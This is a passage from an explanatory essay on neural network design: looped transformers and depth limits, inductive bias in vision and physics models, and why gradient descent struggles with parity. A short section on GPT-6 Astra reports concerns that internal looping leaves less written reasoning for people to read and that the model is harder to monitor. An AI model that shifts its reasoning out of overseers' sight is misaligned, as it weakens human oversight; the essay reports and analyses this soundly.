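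The looped network solved every eight-hop problem when it could make at least eight passes, but did no better than chance with seven. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and four times as many weights solved 77% of six-hop problems but did no better than chance at eight hops. This is what the objection about depth predicts, and on this task looping fixes the problem when the network can make enough passes.

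But at ten hops, the looped network's accuracy fell to chance however many passes it made, so something other than the number of passes was limiting it. A wider version averaged 84% at ten hops, but no version managed twelve.

A Universal Transformer that set its own number of passes also failed on problems with eight or more hops. The two points in question averaged about three passes on one-hop problems but only about 4.5 on problems with eight to twelve hops. The model had learned when to stop from short paths, and it stopped at about the same time on long ones.

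The rule about connected points also helped Chen's network a lot by giving it the shape of the graph. When the facts came as shuffled sentences about who was whose parent, the looped network lost its advantage over fixed-depth transformers and was slightly less accurate than one with more than four times as many weights. After training on chains of two to five relations, the looped network was right about two-thirds of the time on chains of six or seven and was close to guessing on chains of nine.

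### A second chance to look up a fact

Looping should also help with questions such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". If the data has already passed the layer that stores the link from Lennon to his wife, a second pass takes it through that layer again.

Experiments published in July 2026 confirmed that looped transformers do better than ordinary ones for this reason, but the looped ones still failed on some new combinations of facts. The first pass usually found the right intermediate answer, since a simple readout could recover "Lennon" from the network's numbers almost perfectly. But those numbers were quite different from the ones that represent the word "Lennon" in the text. The early layers had learned to look up facts from the word's numbers, and the lookup failed when the same person was represented differently.

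Converting the intermediate result into the familiar form, without further training, nearly closed the gap. A new design that passes back both the continuous numbers and the representation of an actual token did too. Critics of text tend to miss this advantage of written steps. A token carries little information, but its representation is in a form that every layer can already use.

### Passes that do nothing, or do harm

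More passes don't necessarily bring a looped network closer to the right answer. It may stay where it is or move further away. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, trained many small looped networks on puzzles and measured how their internal states changed as the passes continued. In some networks the state settled, while in others it drifted, with tiny differences growing from pass to pass. Many fell in between.

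If the state settles, it can be possible to prove that extra passes won't change the answer. Suppose each pass moves the state half as far as the one before, and the latest moved it by 0.1. All future passes together can then move it by at most 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.1. If the nearest state that would produce a different answer is 0.3 away, more passes can't change the answer, even if it is wrong.

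One of their networks was trained with 16 passes on Sudoku grids that were up to half empty. On emptier grids, it got 19% right with 16 passes and 34% with more passes. These grids were so empty that only about 6% had a single solution, and any legal completion counted as correct, so the test differed from the training task in more than difficulty.

The gain depended on a training penalty on how far the last pass moved the state. With the penalty, the gap between two nearby states shrank by about 6% per pass, but without it the gap grew by about 11%, and accuracy on the emptier grids never got above 3%. When another ablation removed the fresh copy of the puzzle that the network received before each update, the network learned to leave its state unchanged. Some networks modelled on the Universal Transformer reached 95% accuracy on addition at 32 passes, then fell to 5% at 128.

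Larger models can have the same problem. Viakhirev and colleagues tracked Huginn's state for 2,585 tokens and never saw it settle. On a simple test of carrying in addition, Huginn answered 69% of questions correctly with eight passes and none with 32 or more, when it gave the same wrong answer every time. Training a small add-on to pull the state after many passes back towards the state after eight prevented some of this damage, but extra passes still didn't help. On other tests, Huginn's developers had found that gains levelled off after about eight passes for common sense but continued for longer for school mathematics and programming.

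Which updates the gradients go through during training can matter as much as the number of passes. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained their design on the missing-operator puzzles eight times, changing only this choice. Two of the runs both sent gradients through six updates. The first used the last two slow updates and the two fast updates before each, while the second used the last three slow updates and the one fast update before each. On puzzles with larger results than any in training, the first run got 71.16% right and the second got 17.88%, even though the second scored 99.60% on puzzles with results in the training range.

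Each setting had only one run, so some of that difference could be luck. Still, anyone looking only at familiar puzzles would have picked the worse network. Running the finished design for more rounds than in training helped with Sudoku and arithmetic but did little for mazes, the Game of Life or abstract grid puzzles.

### Must the loop be there during training?

Language models run in a loop when they write text, but during most of their training they receive the correct text so far and predict the next token in one pass. They never have to build on their own intermediate results in this kind of training. Chaubard argues in *(Train Time) Recurrence as a necessary condition for General Intelligence* that a loop added after training comes too late.

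Chaubard uses sorting as an example. Suppose people knew only bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Sorting 1,000 items this way can take about 500,000 comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts two halves separately and then combines them, needs about 10,000. A model trained to imitate written examples of bubble sort will learn bubble sort, and running it for longer won't turn that into merge sort. Chaubard argues that to discover better methods, a network must be able to repeat its layers any number of times during training, without anyone specifying what each intermediate state should be.

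Chen has some evidence for the last part. When training also measured the error after each pass, even with a small weight, the wider network's accuracy on ten-hop paths fell from 84% to chance. Rewarding early answers had taught the network to guess early using a shortcut, probably clues such as how many connections a point had. After a single pass, it got 65% to 70% of twelve-hop problems right, although no information could have travelled that far.

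The argument is weaker against reasoning models, because their training does include a loop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which models try different strategies and learn to recognise their mistakes. During this kind of training, a model reads the steps it has written and is rewarded for the outcome, so nobody has to supply the intermediate steps. If merge sort led to more reward than bubble sort, the model could in principle learn it.

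Chaubard anticipates and rejects this reply, predicting that such a model "will never learn a new way to prove theorems". That prediction is hard to maintain after the recent AI proofs that VP and VNP differ, which people had failed for decades to find. The companies haven't published these systems' designs, so some may also have internal loops. Even so, the general claim that text-based training can only teach a model to repeat known methods now needs much better evidence than the sorting example.

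### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Looping was mostly a research topic until The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article claimed that Astra uses a technique similar to Huginn's and that OpenAI limits its use to keep the written reasoning readable.

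Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" and said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He mentioned "architecture changes" but not loops, and his statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so his comparison gives no figure for Astra's depth.

In the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, Kahn (2026) treats the looping as fact and reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited it. If that paraphrase is accurate, they confirmed the technique. Pachocki also promised more details about the design, but the part of the system card on Astra's data and training doesn't describe it. Astra probably uses loops, but the number of loops and the layers involved aren't public. The forum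 post's figure of three or four passes is a guess.

Some safety researchers worry that looping will leave people with less reasoning to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but doesn't mention loops.

If Pachocki is right that Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, the limit on depth still applies to Astra. Its depth is fixed, and any computation it does before writing its first token has to fit within that depth.

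### How well Astra answers without writing steps

It can do a surprising amount within that depth. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports its results on 37 of the tests that Ward and colleagues had used to measure what models can do without written reasoning. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
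|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract grid puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The best guess in the post is that Astra has a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes a person 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The researchers' earlier forecast, described from memory in the post, was 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

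That estimate is much less reliable than the scores. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the tests, which left too few hard questions to show where its ability runs out. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer tests gives 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. To get a sensible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary tests with problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The assumption is reasonable, but the resulting estimate of 19 minutes depends heavily on it.

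Astra's mathematics score also rose by about 12 points when the prompt included 500 filler tokens. As with earlier models, this means it already had enough layers for the additional problems it solved.

Chains of remembered facts are a more direct test of whether a model can take several steps in one pass. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both answered 24 newly written prompts at least 20 times each, with instructions to give the answer immediately. The service reported no hidden reasoning tokens. Several prompts asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one whose name is on a certain city's airport. The prompts identified the city in more or less roundabout ways:

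| How the prompt identified the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

In the table, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, but its accuracy fell with each additional fact it had to find. Neither model could decode a message from a single example of a cipher.

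Looping is a plausible explanation, because each pass gives the model another chance to look up facts stored in early layers, and the numbers it passes back hold far more information than a token could. But Astra and Sol may also differ in size, training data and training methods, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about either model to tell whether looping was responsible. The same uncertainty applies to another set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored 99.9% and Sol scored 7.8%.

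In Greenblatt's tests, earlier models also improved a great deal at this kind of question without any known change to their design. OpenAI reportedly attributes Astra's gains to a more capable model, not to recurrence. That explanation doesn't show how the model looks up four or five facts in a row, but better training could make each lookup more reliable or store facts where later layers can access them.

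Isolating the effect of looping would require training two versions of the model on the same data, one with repeated layers and one with the same number of different layers, and giving both the same questions. Running Astra itself with fewer passes would be easier but less reliable, since a model trained with several passes might do badly with one pass for other reasons. Only OpenAI can run these tests, and it hasn't published results from them.

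## Must structure be built in, or can data supply it?

A looped network reuses its weights from one step to the next, and a convolutional network reuses them from one part of an image to another. Both designs build in an assumption about the problem before training starts. A fully connected network has far fewer built-in assumptions, so it has to learn more from examples. Critics say it therefore needs too many examples, and that general intelligence depends on starting with the right structure. Others say a network will learn whatever structure it needs if it has enough data.

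### What 1,728 weights assume

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all. A fully connected layer of 1,000 units has a weight from every input to every unit, or about 150 million weights. A convolutional layer with 64 filters, each covering a 3-by-3 window in three colours, has only 64 × 27 = 1,728 weights.

The layer reduces the number of weights more than the amount of computation. It applies each filter at 50,176 positions, so it does about 87 million multiplications and has 3.2 million outputs. A fully connected layer with that many outputs would need about 480 billion weights.

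A convolutional layer is really a fully connected layer with restrictions, as Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, show with a tiny example. Suppose a 2-by-2 filter with weights f₁ to f₄ slides across an image two pixels high and three pixels wide. It fits in two positions, so the table of weights has two rows, with one column for each of the six pixels:

f₁ f₂ 0 f₃ f₄ 0

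0 f₁ f₂ 0 f₃ f₄

A fully connected layer could have 12 different weights here. The convolution fixes four of them at zero and makes the other eight share four values. The zeros build in the assumption that nearby pixels matter together, and the shared values build in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

A fully connected layer can compute anything that a convolution of the same size can. The convolution's advantage is that training has far fewer wrong answers to rule out. A filter that responds to a whisker in the top left of a picture will also respond to one in the bottom right, even if no training picture had a whisker there. A fully connected network would have to learn about whiskers separately in each place, and its responses would only ever be approximately the same. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes built-in properties like the convolution's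 as guarantees that no amount of training data can supply.

The assumptions can also be wrong. If someone rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random way, a convolutional network would do much worse, while a fully connected network would learn just as well as before because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours.

### Replacing convolution with more pictures

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, an image classifier without most of this structure. The model cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats them like the words of a text. It has to learn from scratch which patches are next to each other.

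After training on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled photographs, the Vision Transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When it was trained beforehand on about 300 million other pictures, it reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. A large convolutional network with the same extra data reached 87.54% and took about four times as much computation to train. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

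A year later, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, took out attention as well. Their design alternates between two small fully connected networks, one that works within each patch and one that combines information across patches. Their paper also gives results for a newer convolutional network, NFNet, which make the conclusion about scale look too strong. These are the percentages of ImageNet pictures that each design classified correctly:

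| Design | Trained on ImageNet alone | Trained first on 300 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet (convolutional) | 86.5 | 89.2 |
| Vision Transformer | about 79 | 88.6 |
| MLP-Mixer | 76.4 | 87.9 |

The networks differ in size and image resolution, so small differences in their results mean little. But with more data, the convolutional network's lead over MLP-Mixer shrank from about ten points to just over one. The added data made up for most of the missing structure.

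The two newer designs also have some structure built in. Both cut the picture into patches and use the same weights for every patch, so they keep a weaker form of convolution's two assumptions. Tolstikhin and colleagues acknowledge that MLP-Mixer can be seen as "a very special CNN" (convolutional neural network).

### A network that sees no neighbours

Bachmann and colleagues went the whole way and trained networks that take in every pixel at once, without patches or shared weights. They shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels to keep the first layer manageable. The largest network had 124 million weights. They compared their networks with ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on two collections of little photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 categories) and on ImageNet:

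| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no extra pictures | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| Fully connected, trained first on 12 million pictures | 95.5% | 82.6% | 51.5% |
| ResNet18, no extra pictures | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

With extra data, the fully connected network outperformed ResNet18 on the two easier tests. Training also took little computing power. One pass through the 12 million pictures took about 450 seconds on a single graphics card, so the full 800 passes would take around 100 hours.

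On ImageNet, however, the fully connected network scored 18 points below ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on far fewer pictures, though with the advantage of full resolution. The fully connected network struggled partly because objects in ImageNet are often off-centre. Averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each picture raised its score from 43.3% to 51.5%, and the table uses the higher score.

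The abstract of *Scaling MLPs* says that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias, but the experiments also depended on structure introduced by altering the training pictures. Bachmann and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped the pictures and blended pairs of them. Without these changes, a network trained on 12 million pictures scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10, lower than the 75.4% scored by a network trained with the changes on only CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training pictures.

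Flipping and cropping rely on a person's knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left or faces the other way. A convolutional network has part of that knowledge built into its wiring, but here the data supplied it. This is still an argument against having to design special networks, but the network didn't discover the structure of images unaided.

The best way to divide computing between network size and data also changes when a network has less built-in structure. For transformers trained on text, earlier research found that the number of weights and the amount of data should grow equally fast. Bachmann and colleagues found that with ten times the computing, a fully connected network should have about 2.2 times the weights and 4.5 times the examples. They lacked the resources to test whether fully connected networks would eventually overtake networks with more built-in structure,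 as transformers had overtaken some convolutional networks.

### Structure that depends on the input

Attention assumes much less about where things are. Three tables of weights turn each token's numbers into a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i gives to token j is

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where q is a query, k is a key, d is the length of each, and the sum covers all the tokens that i can draw on. If the scores q · k / √d for three tokens are 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Change the text so that the scores become 0, 2 and 0, and most of the weight moves to the second token, although every stored number in the network is the same as before.

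The basic operation here is multiplying one quantity that depends on the input by another. A fully connected network can only multiply inputs by fixed weights, so it has to approximate these products. One way is to use

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)²

and approximate each square with a ten-unit chain of straight lines, like the earlier one for x². Twenty units can then multiply two numbers between 0 and 1 to within 0.0025.

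An attention head with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each, working on a text of 1,000 tokens, handles about 500,000 pairs of tokens. Each pair requires 64 multiplications for the score and 64 for the weighted sum. At 20 units per multiplication, a feedforward network would need about 1.3 billion units to copy them, not counting the exponentials and divisions. It would also have to learn the same multiplication separately for every pair of positions. In a model as wide as the smallest GPT-2, the head's query, key and value matrices hold 147,456 weights in total, and the same weights work for a text of any length.

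But a fully connected network doesn't have to copy attention to do the same job. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) tested whether such networks can learn a new task from examples in the input while their weights stay fixed, an ability researchers often credit to attention. In one test, each input contained several points x with their values y, where y = x · β plus noise. The hidden list of numbers β was different for each input, so the network had to work it out from the examples and then predict y for a new point.

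With enough computing power, fully connected networks came close to the best possible accuracy, as transformers did. The fully connected networks failed when the input held more than 26 examples, but MLP-Mixer handled long inputs without trouble. On a similar test with categories instead of values, the fully connected networks also handled longer inputs without trouble.

Fully connected networks beat transformers at spotting the odd one out among six points. After training with the odd point at a fixed distance from the centre of the others, the fully connected networks could still find it when it was much farther away, while the transformers got worse. This counts against the strongest claims about what fully connected networks can't do, including Byrnes's remark that no amount of computing power would let one do what a transformer does.

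Tong and Pehlevan's inputs, though, were short lists of numbers in fixed places, and the supply of training examples was endless. The same is true of *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), in which a network without attention learned a small multiplication task faster than a transformer. That network received the two numbers side by side, so it did not need to locate them. Attention should help most in long texts, where the relevant word can be anywhere.

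### When the assumption is exactly true

The image experiments suggest that built-in structure matters less as data grows. Physics is a harder test of that idea, because the designer can build in something known to be true. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network is equivariant if rotating its input always rotates its output to match, whatever its weights.

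Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (*Does equivariance matter at scale?*, 2024) trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict how solid objects move and collide. The equivariant transformer needed less data, but the ordinary one caught up when trained long enough on randomly rotated copies of the same scenes. But with unlimited data and equal computing power, the equivariant transformer stayed ahead by a similar factor across a thousandfold range of computing power.

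For molecules, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grew. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples. In each case the error fell in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computing and γ depends on the design:

| What the design builds in | γ | Extra computing needed to halve the error |
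|---|---|---|
| No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | about 130 times |
| Directions that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | about 55 times |
| Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | about 15 times |
| More detailed directional information | 0.403 | about 6 times |

Training the first design to respect the symmetry didn't produce the same improvement. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry and, separately, training on rotated copies of the molecules, but γ stayed at about 0.14.

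The four designs differ in more than their symmetry, so symmetry may not explain the whole difference in their results. Brehmer and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between two transformers and found that the advantage of built-in symmetry stayed steady instead of growing. More computing did not eliminate the advantage in either experiment. But some of the most successful protein models don't have built-in rotational symmetry, so the benefit evidently depends on the task and on how efficiently the symmetric design runs.

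### What a specialised design gives up

General intelligence needs assumptions that help with many kinds of problem, and these are harder to find than the symmetries of molecules. Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for better assumptions in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) by letting training reshape the nonlinear functions inside small transformers to suit a particular task. They then froze these functions and trained new networks from scratch with them.

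The customised networks learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than standard ones. When Teney and colleagues used a design customised for one task on another, most of the benefit vanished, and many designs did worse than a standard transformer. The gains on English text and computer code were small but carried over from one dataset to another. So the standard transformer already has a fairly good inductive bias for language but a poor one for arithmetic.

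Standard attention isn't the best possible structure for language. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) describes a form of attention that devotes more computation to nearby characters than to distant ones. In six-layer language models, it did better than standard attention at every width tested. These models are tiny by current standards, and the difference may shrink in large ones.

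Another approach is to describe the data in words and give the description to a large language model. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on how well this works for data such as tables, molecules and networks of connections. Language models did well when there were very few examples. But in one experiment, describing the same network in different ways changed a model's accuracy by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. A design that builds in the structure of such networks would give the same answer however the network was described.

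Rezaee also found that researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry had each tried representing their data as text, run into limits, and added a separate component for structure. Rezaee alone chose the papers, and three fields are a small sample, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large enough language model makes special structure unnecessary.

### What the "Bitter Lesson" claims

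The best-known argument against building in structure is the "bitter lesson" that Byrnes discussed. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) accepts that built-in human knowledge helps at first, but argues that it holds back progress in the long run. He gives chess, Go, speech recognition and vision as examples. In chess, programs based on human understanding of the game lost to massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat the statistical methods.

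People often take this to mean that the design with the fewest assumptions will perform best in the end. On that reading, fully connected networks should eventually replace transformers. Gwern's bibliography of research on these networks, the *‘MLP NN’ directory*, calls them "a possible future Bitter Lesson".

Byrnes rejected that reading, and Sutton's essay doesn't support it either. Sutton names only two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, and these include many designs. The statistical methods that won in speech recognition were general, but better methods still replaced them. In vision, Sutton credits networks that use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and convolution is an assumption about space that people built in.

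Every learning method needs assumptions. Suppose a network has learned the right answers for three of the four possible pairs of bits. Those answers don't determine the fourth, so the network's guess depends on its assumptions, or inductive bias. All guesses do equally well when averaged over every possible rule, a result called the no-free-lunch theorem. A general method therefore needs assumptions that suit a wide range of real problems.

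This more modest reading also has a weakness, because no failure could count against it. A defender can always reply that the wrong general method was used. It is better to test Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge stops helping in the long run. Sutton lists symmetries among the things designers should leave out, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that, for molecules, the benefit of a built-in symmetry grew over the whole range they tested. Their result is a counterexample so far, although a larger experiment could still reverse it.

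### The case for innate structure

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that learning needs more built-in structure than most neural networks have. In one of his examples, a fully connected network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it will typically answer 1110, whereas most people would conclude that the task is to copy.

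Backpropagation leaves a weight unchanged when its input is 0, so a network trained to copy binary numbers, but shown only even ones, never learns to copy a 1 in the last place. A network that used the same weights for every digit would get the answer right, because it would have learned to copy a 1 in the other places. More even numbers could not fix the problem, because every even number also fits the rule that the last digit is always 0.

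In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that people learn quickly because they have "start-up software", such as a basic understanding of physical objects and of other people's goals. They noted that a neural network that had played the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Later networks scored far higher, but after just as much play.

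Language shows a similar gap. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age 13, whereas even Allen-Zhu's research models were trained on about 10,000 times as much. Yet transformers write grammatical sentences without built-in rules of grammar. So enough data can replace innate knowledge of grammar, and the remaining objection is how much data it takes.

Needing a lot of text to learn may not matter for a system that can read most of the internet. Such inefficiency matters a great deal when examples are scarce, as in a new job or a new branch of science. Even then, a large model may have much to build on from its earlier training.

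The comparison with children also leaves out evolution, which improved the brain's starting point over hundreds of millions of years. The human genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes, less than the weights of many small language models, so it has room for general tendencies and ways of learning but not for a vast store of facts. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) infers from the varied structure of the cortex that AI should combine differently built parts. But anatomy alone doesn't show which differences matter for intelligence, and Seol reports no experiment testing the proposed design.

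Lake and colleagues took no position on whether people are born with their start-up software or learn it in infancy. An artificial network could also acquire it through early training. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) explores a version of this idea by training language models on artificial grammars, simple simulated worlds, piano music or protein sequences before any language. If this can reduce the amount of text a model needs, critics could be right that a good starting point is valuable but wrong that people must design it by hand.

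## Can backpropagation find the solutions that a network could represent?

A network's starting weights matter because training changes them only in small steps. The training method, gradient descent, chooses each step using the gradient, which is the list of the error's derivatives with respect to the weights. Gradient descent may not reach good weights even when they exist, and the weights it does reach may produce the right answers in such a muddled way that later learning can't build on them.

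### Thirty switches and a lamp

In a variant of the parity problem, the learner doesn't know which inputs count. For example, a row of 30 switches might control a lamp. Someone has secretly picked some of the switches, and the lamp is on whenever an odd number of the picked switches are on. The learner sees random settings of the switches, each with the state of the lamp, and has to predict the lamp's state for new settings.

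A small network can solve it. As before, parity needs only one hidden unit for each input that counts. Thirty hidden units, with fewer than 1,000 weights in all, are enough for any secret choice of switches, because each unit can give the picked switches a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.

Training doesn't find these weights. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with ten hidden units per input, far more than the problem requires. After the same amount of training, networks with more inputs were less accurate, and at around 30 inputs they did no better than guessing.

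The examples contain plenty of information about the secret choice. If only switches 2, 5 and 9 are on and the lamp is on, then the secret choice must include an odd number of those three. Every example gives an equation like this, and Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations, almost always finds the secret choice from 40 random examples.

### How little the gradient reveals

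On the parity task, a network that uses only 29 of the 30 relevant switches is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing, so its error doesn't show that it is close to the solution.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. Let h be 1 or −1 depending on the lamp, and let p be the network's output. With the squared error ½(p − h)², the derivative for one weight is

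(average of p·g) − (average of h·g)

where g is the derivative of the output for that weight and the averages cover all settings of the switches. The first average is the same for every secret choice, so only the second can guide training towards the right one. It measures the correlation between g and the lamp.

Each secret choice gives a different rule for the lamp, and any two rules agree on exactly half of the settings. The rules are therefore uncorrelated with each other, and g can't correlate strongly with many of them. With d switches there are 2^d rules, and the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to the average of g². The typical squared correlation is therefore that average divided by 2^d. Adding this up over all the weights gives

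variance of the gradient across rules ≤ G² / 2^d

where G² is an upper limit on the sum of the averages of g².

For 30 switches, 2^d is about 1.07 billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret choice is typically no larger than G/32,768. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of m random examples, and the estimate is typically off by about G/√m. The batch would need about a billion examples, as many as there are settings of the switches, before the useful part stood out from the noise.

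The theorem applies to every network design, so adding layers or loops wouldn't remove the difficulty. It therefore gives no reason to prefer recurrent networks to feedforward ones. The difficulty is also unrelated to gradients shrinking as they pass back through repeated layers.

The problem gets much easier when only a few switches count, because there are fewer rules to tell apart:

| Switches that count | Possible rules | Upper limit on the useful part of the gradient |
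|---|---|---|
| Any number of the 30 | 1,073,741,824 | G/32,768 |
| Exactly three | 4,060 | G/64 |
| Exactly two | 435 | G/21 |

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that stochastic gradient descent, which uses one or a few examples at a time, learns parities "near the computational limit". Most everyday tasks are easier than parities because a partial solution improves accuracy. For example, a network that has learned to detect fur but not whiskers will recognise cats better than chance.

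### Starting weights that contain a learning algorithm

The theorem about gradients doesn't quite prove that gradient descent must fail, because the formal proof of failure assumes a tiny error in every gradient, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that an algorithm can reconstruct the parity rule from the gradients for a list of random inputs, since each gradient depends on the right answer for its own input. Averaging the gradients over all inputs hides the rule.

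*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) used this to prove that if some algorithm can learn a type of problem from a polynomial number of examples in polynomial time, then a network of polynomial size can learn it about as accurately when trained by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. This includes parity, and it holds even with some noise in the gradients.

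Training normally starts from random weights, but Abbe and Sandon's network starts from weights constructed to make it imitate the other learning algorithm as gradient descent changes them. For parity, the network could in effect carry out Gaussian elimination. The starting weights don't contain the answer, because they don't depend on which switches count. But anyone able to construct them could run the original algorithm directly, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use the network instead.

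The result also depends on using one example at a time. For random parities over d inputs, Abbe and Sandon proved that

error rate ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ)(1/m + 2^(−d))^(1/4)

where m is the number of examples in each batch, σ is the amount of noise in the gradients, and J is the total size of the gradients when the same network trains on random answers. With m = 1, the last bracket is greater than 1 and the bound rules out very little. If m and d are large enough compared with J/σ, the error rate has to be close to 1/2, which is guessing.

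The theorem refutes the claim that gradient descent is too weak to learn such things at all, but the hard part then becomes finding the right starting weights. Earlier training also gives a network non-random starting weights, which may let it learn things that a fresh network can't. But the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would produce weights as useful as Abbe and Sandon's.

### Supplying the steps in between

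Parity also becomes easy to learn if training provides the right answers to intermediate steps. Noam Wies and colleagues proved this for recurrent networks, and *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extended the result to a simple transformer.

Suppose the parity depends on eight of the 30 inputs. The transformer first writes the parity of each of four pairs, then combines those four results into two, and those two into one. Each of these seven steps combines only two numbers. When training supplies the correct result of every step, the transformer can learn the whole procedure in a single gradient update. The table above suggests that this is easier because there are only 435 possible pairs among 30 inputs, compared with about a billion possible subsets.

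Kim and Suzuki made the task easier by fixing part of the network to compute the parity of two numbers, so training only had to find which two to combine at each step. A bigger limitation is that whoever supplies the correct intermediate parities must already know which inputs count, so the network is taught the solution rather than left to discover it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found the same effect with pictures. Each picture showed a line that sloped up or down, and the network had to work out the parity of the slopes in a group of pictures. Trained only on the final answer, the network succeeded with groups of one or two but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 training steps. When training also included the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough. Recognising a slope and computing the parity of three bits are each easy, but the final answer alone gave the network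 too little information to learn both together.

These results are compatible with those from Chen's looped network, which did worse when training measured its error after every pass. That network had to give the final answer each time, which rewarded early guessing, whereas Kim and Suzuki's transformer had to answer a smaller question correctly at each step.

Language models get some of this help from ordinary text, which contains many worked solutions. Training that rewards only the final result is closer to the experiment with three pictures, and it works only if the model sometimes reaches the right answer, either by chance or by using what it already knows.

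### Two networks that draw the same skull

Even when gradient descent reaches the right answers, it may do so in a disorganised way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw nearly the same picture of a skull.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing one or more parents from a set of 15. The program then made the next generation by varying the networks that drew the parents. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputting the pixel's colour. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network, with the same layers but random initial weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

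These networks are simple enough that we can see what every unit does, by running a network for every pixel and recording each hidden unit's outputs as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures were mostly symmetrical from the early layers on, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, they were irregular patchworks, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

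Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" and "entangled". It is fractured because the network splits information that belongs together into disconnected pieces, so it calculates the two halves of the skull separately. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other.

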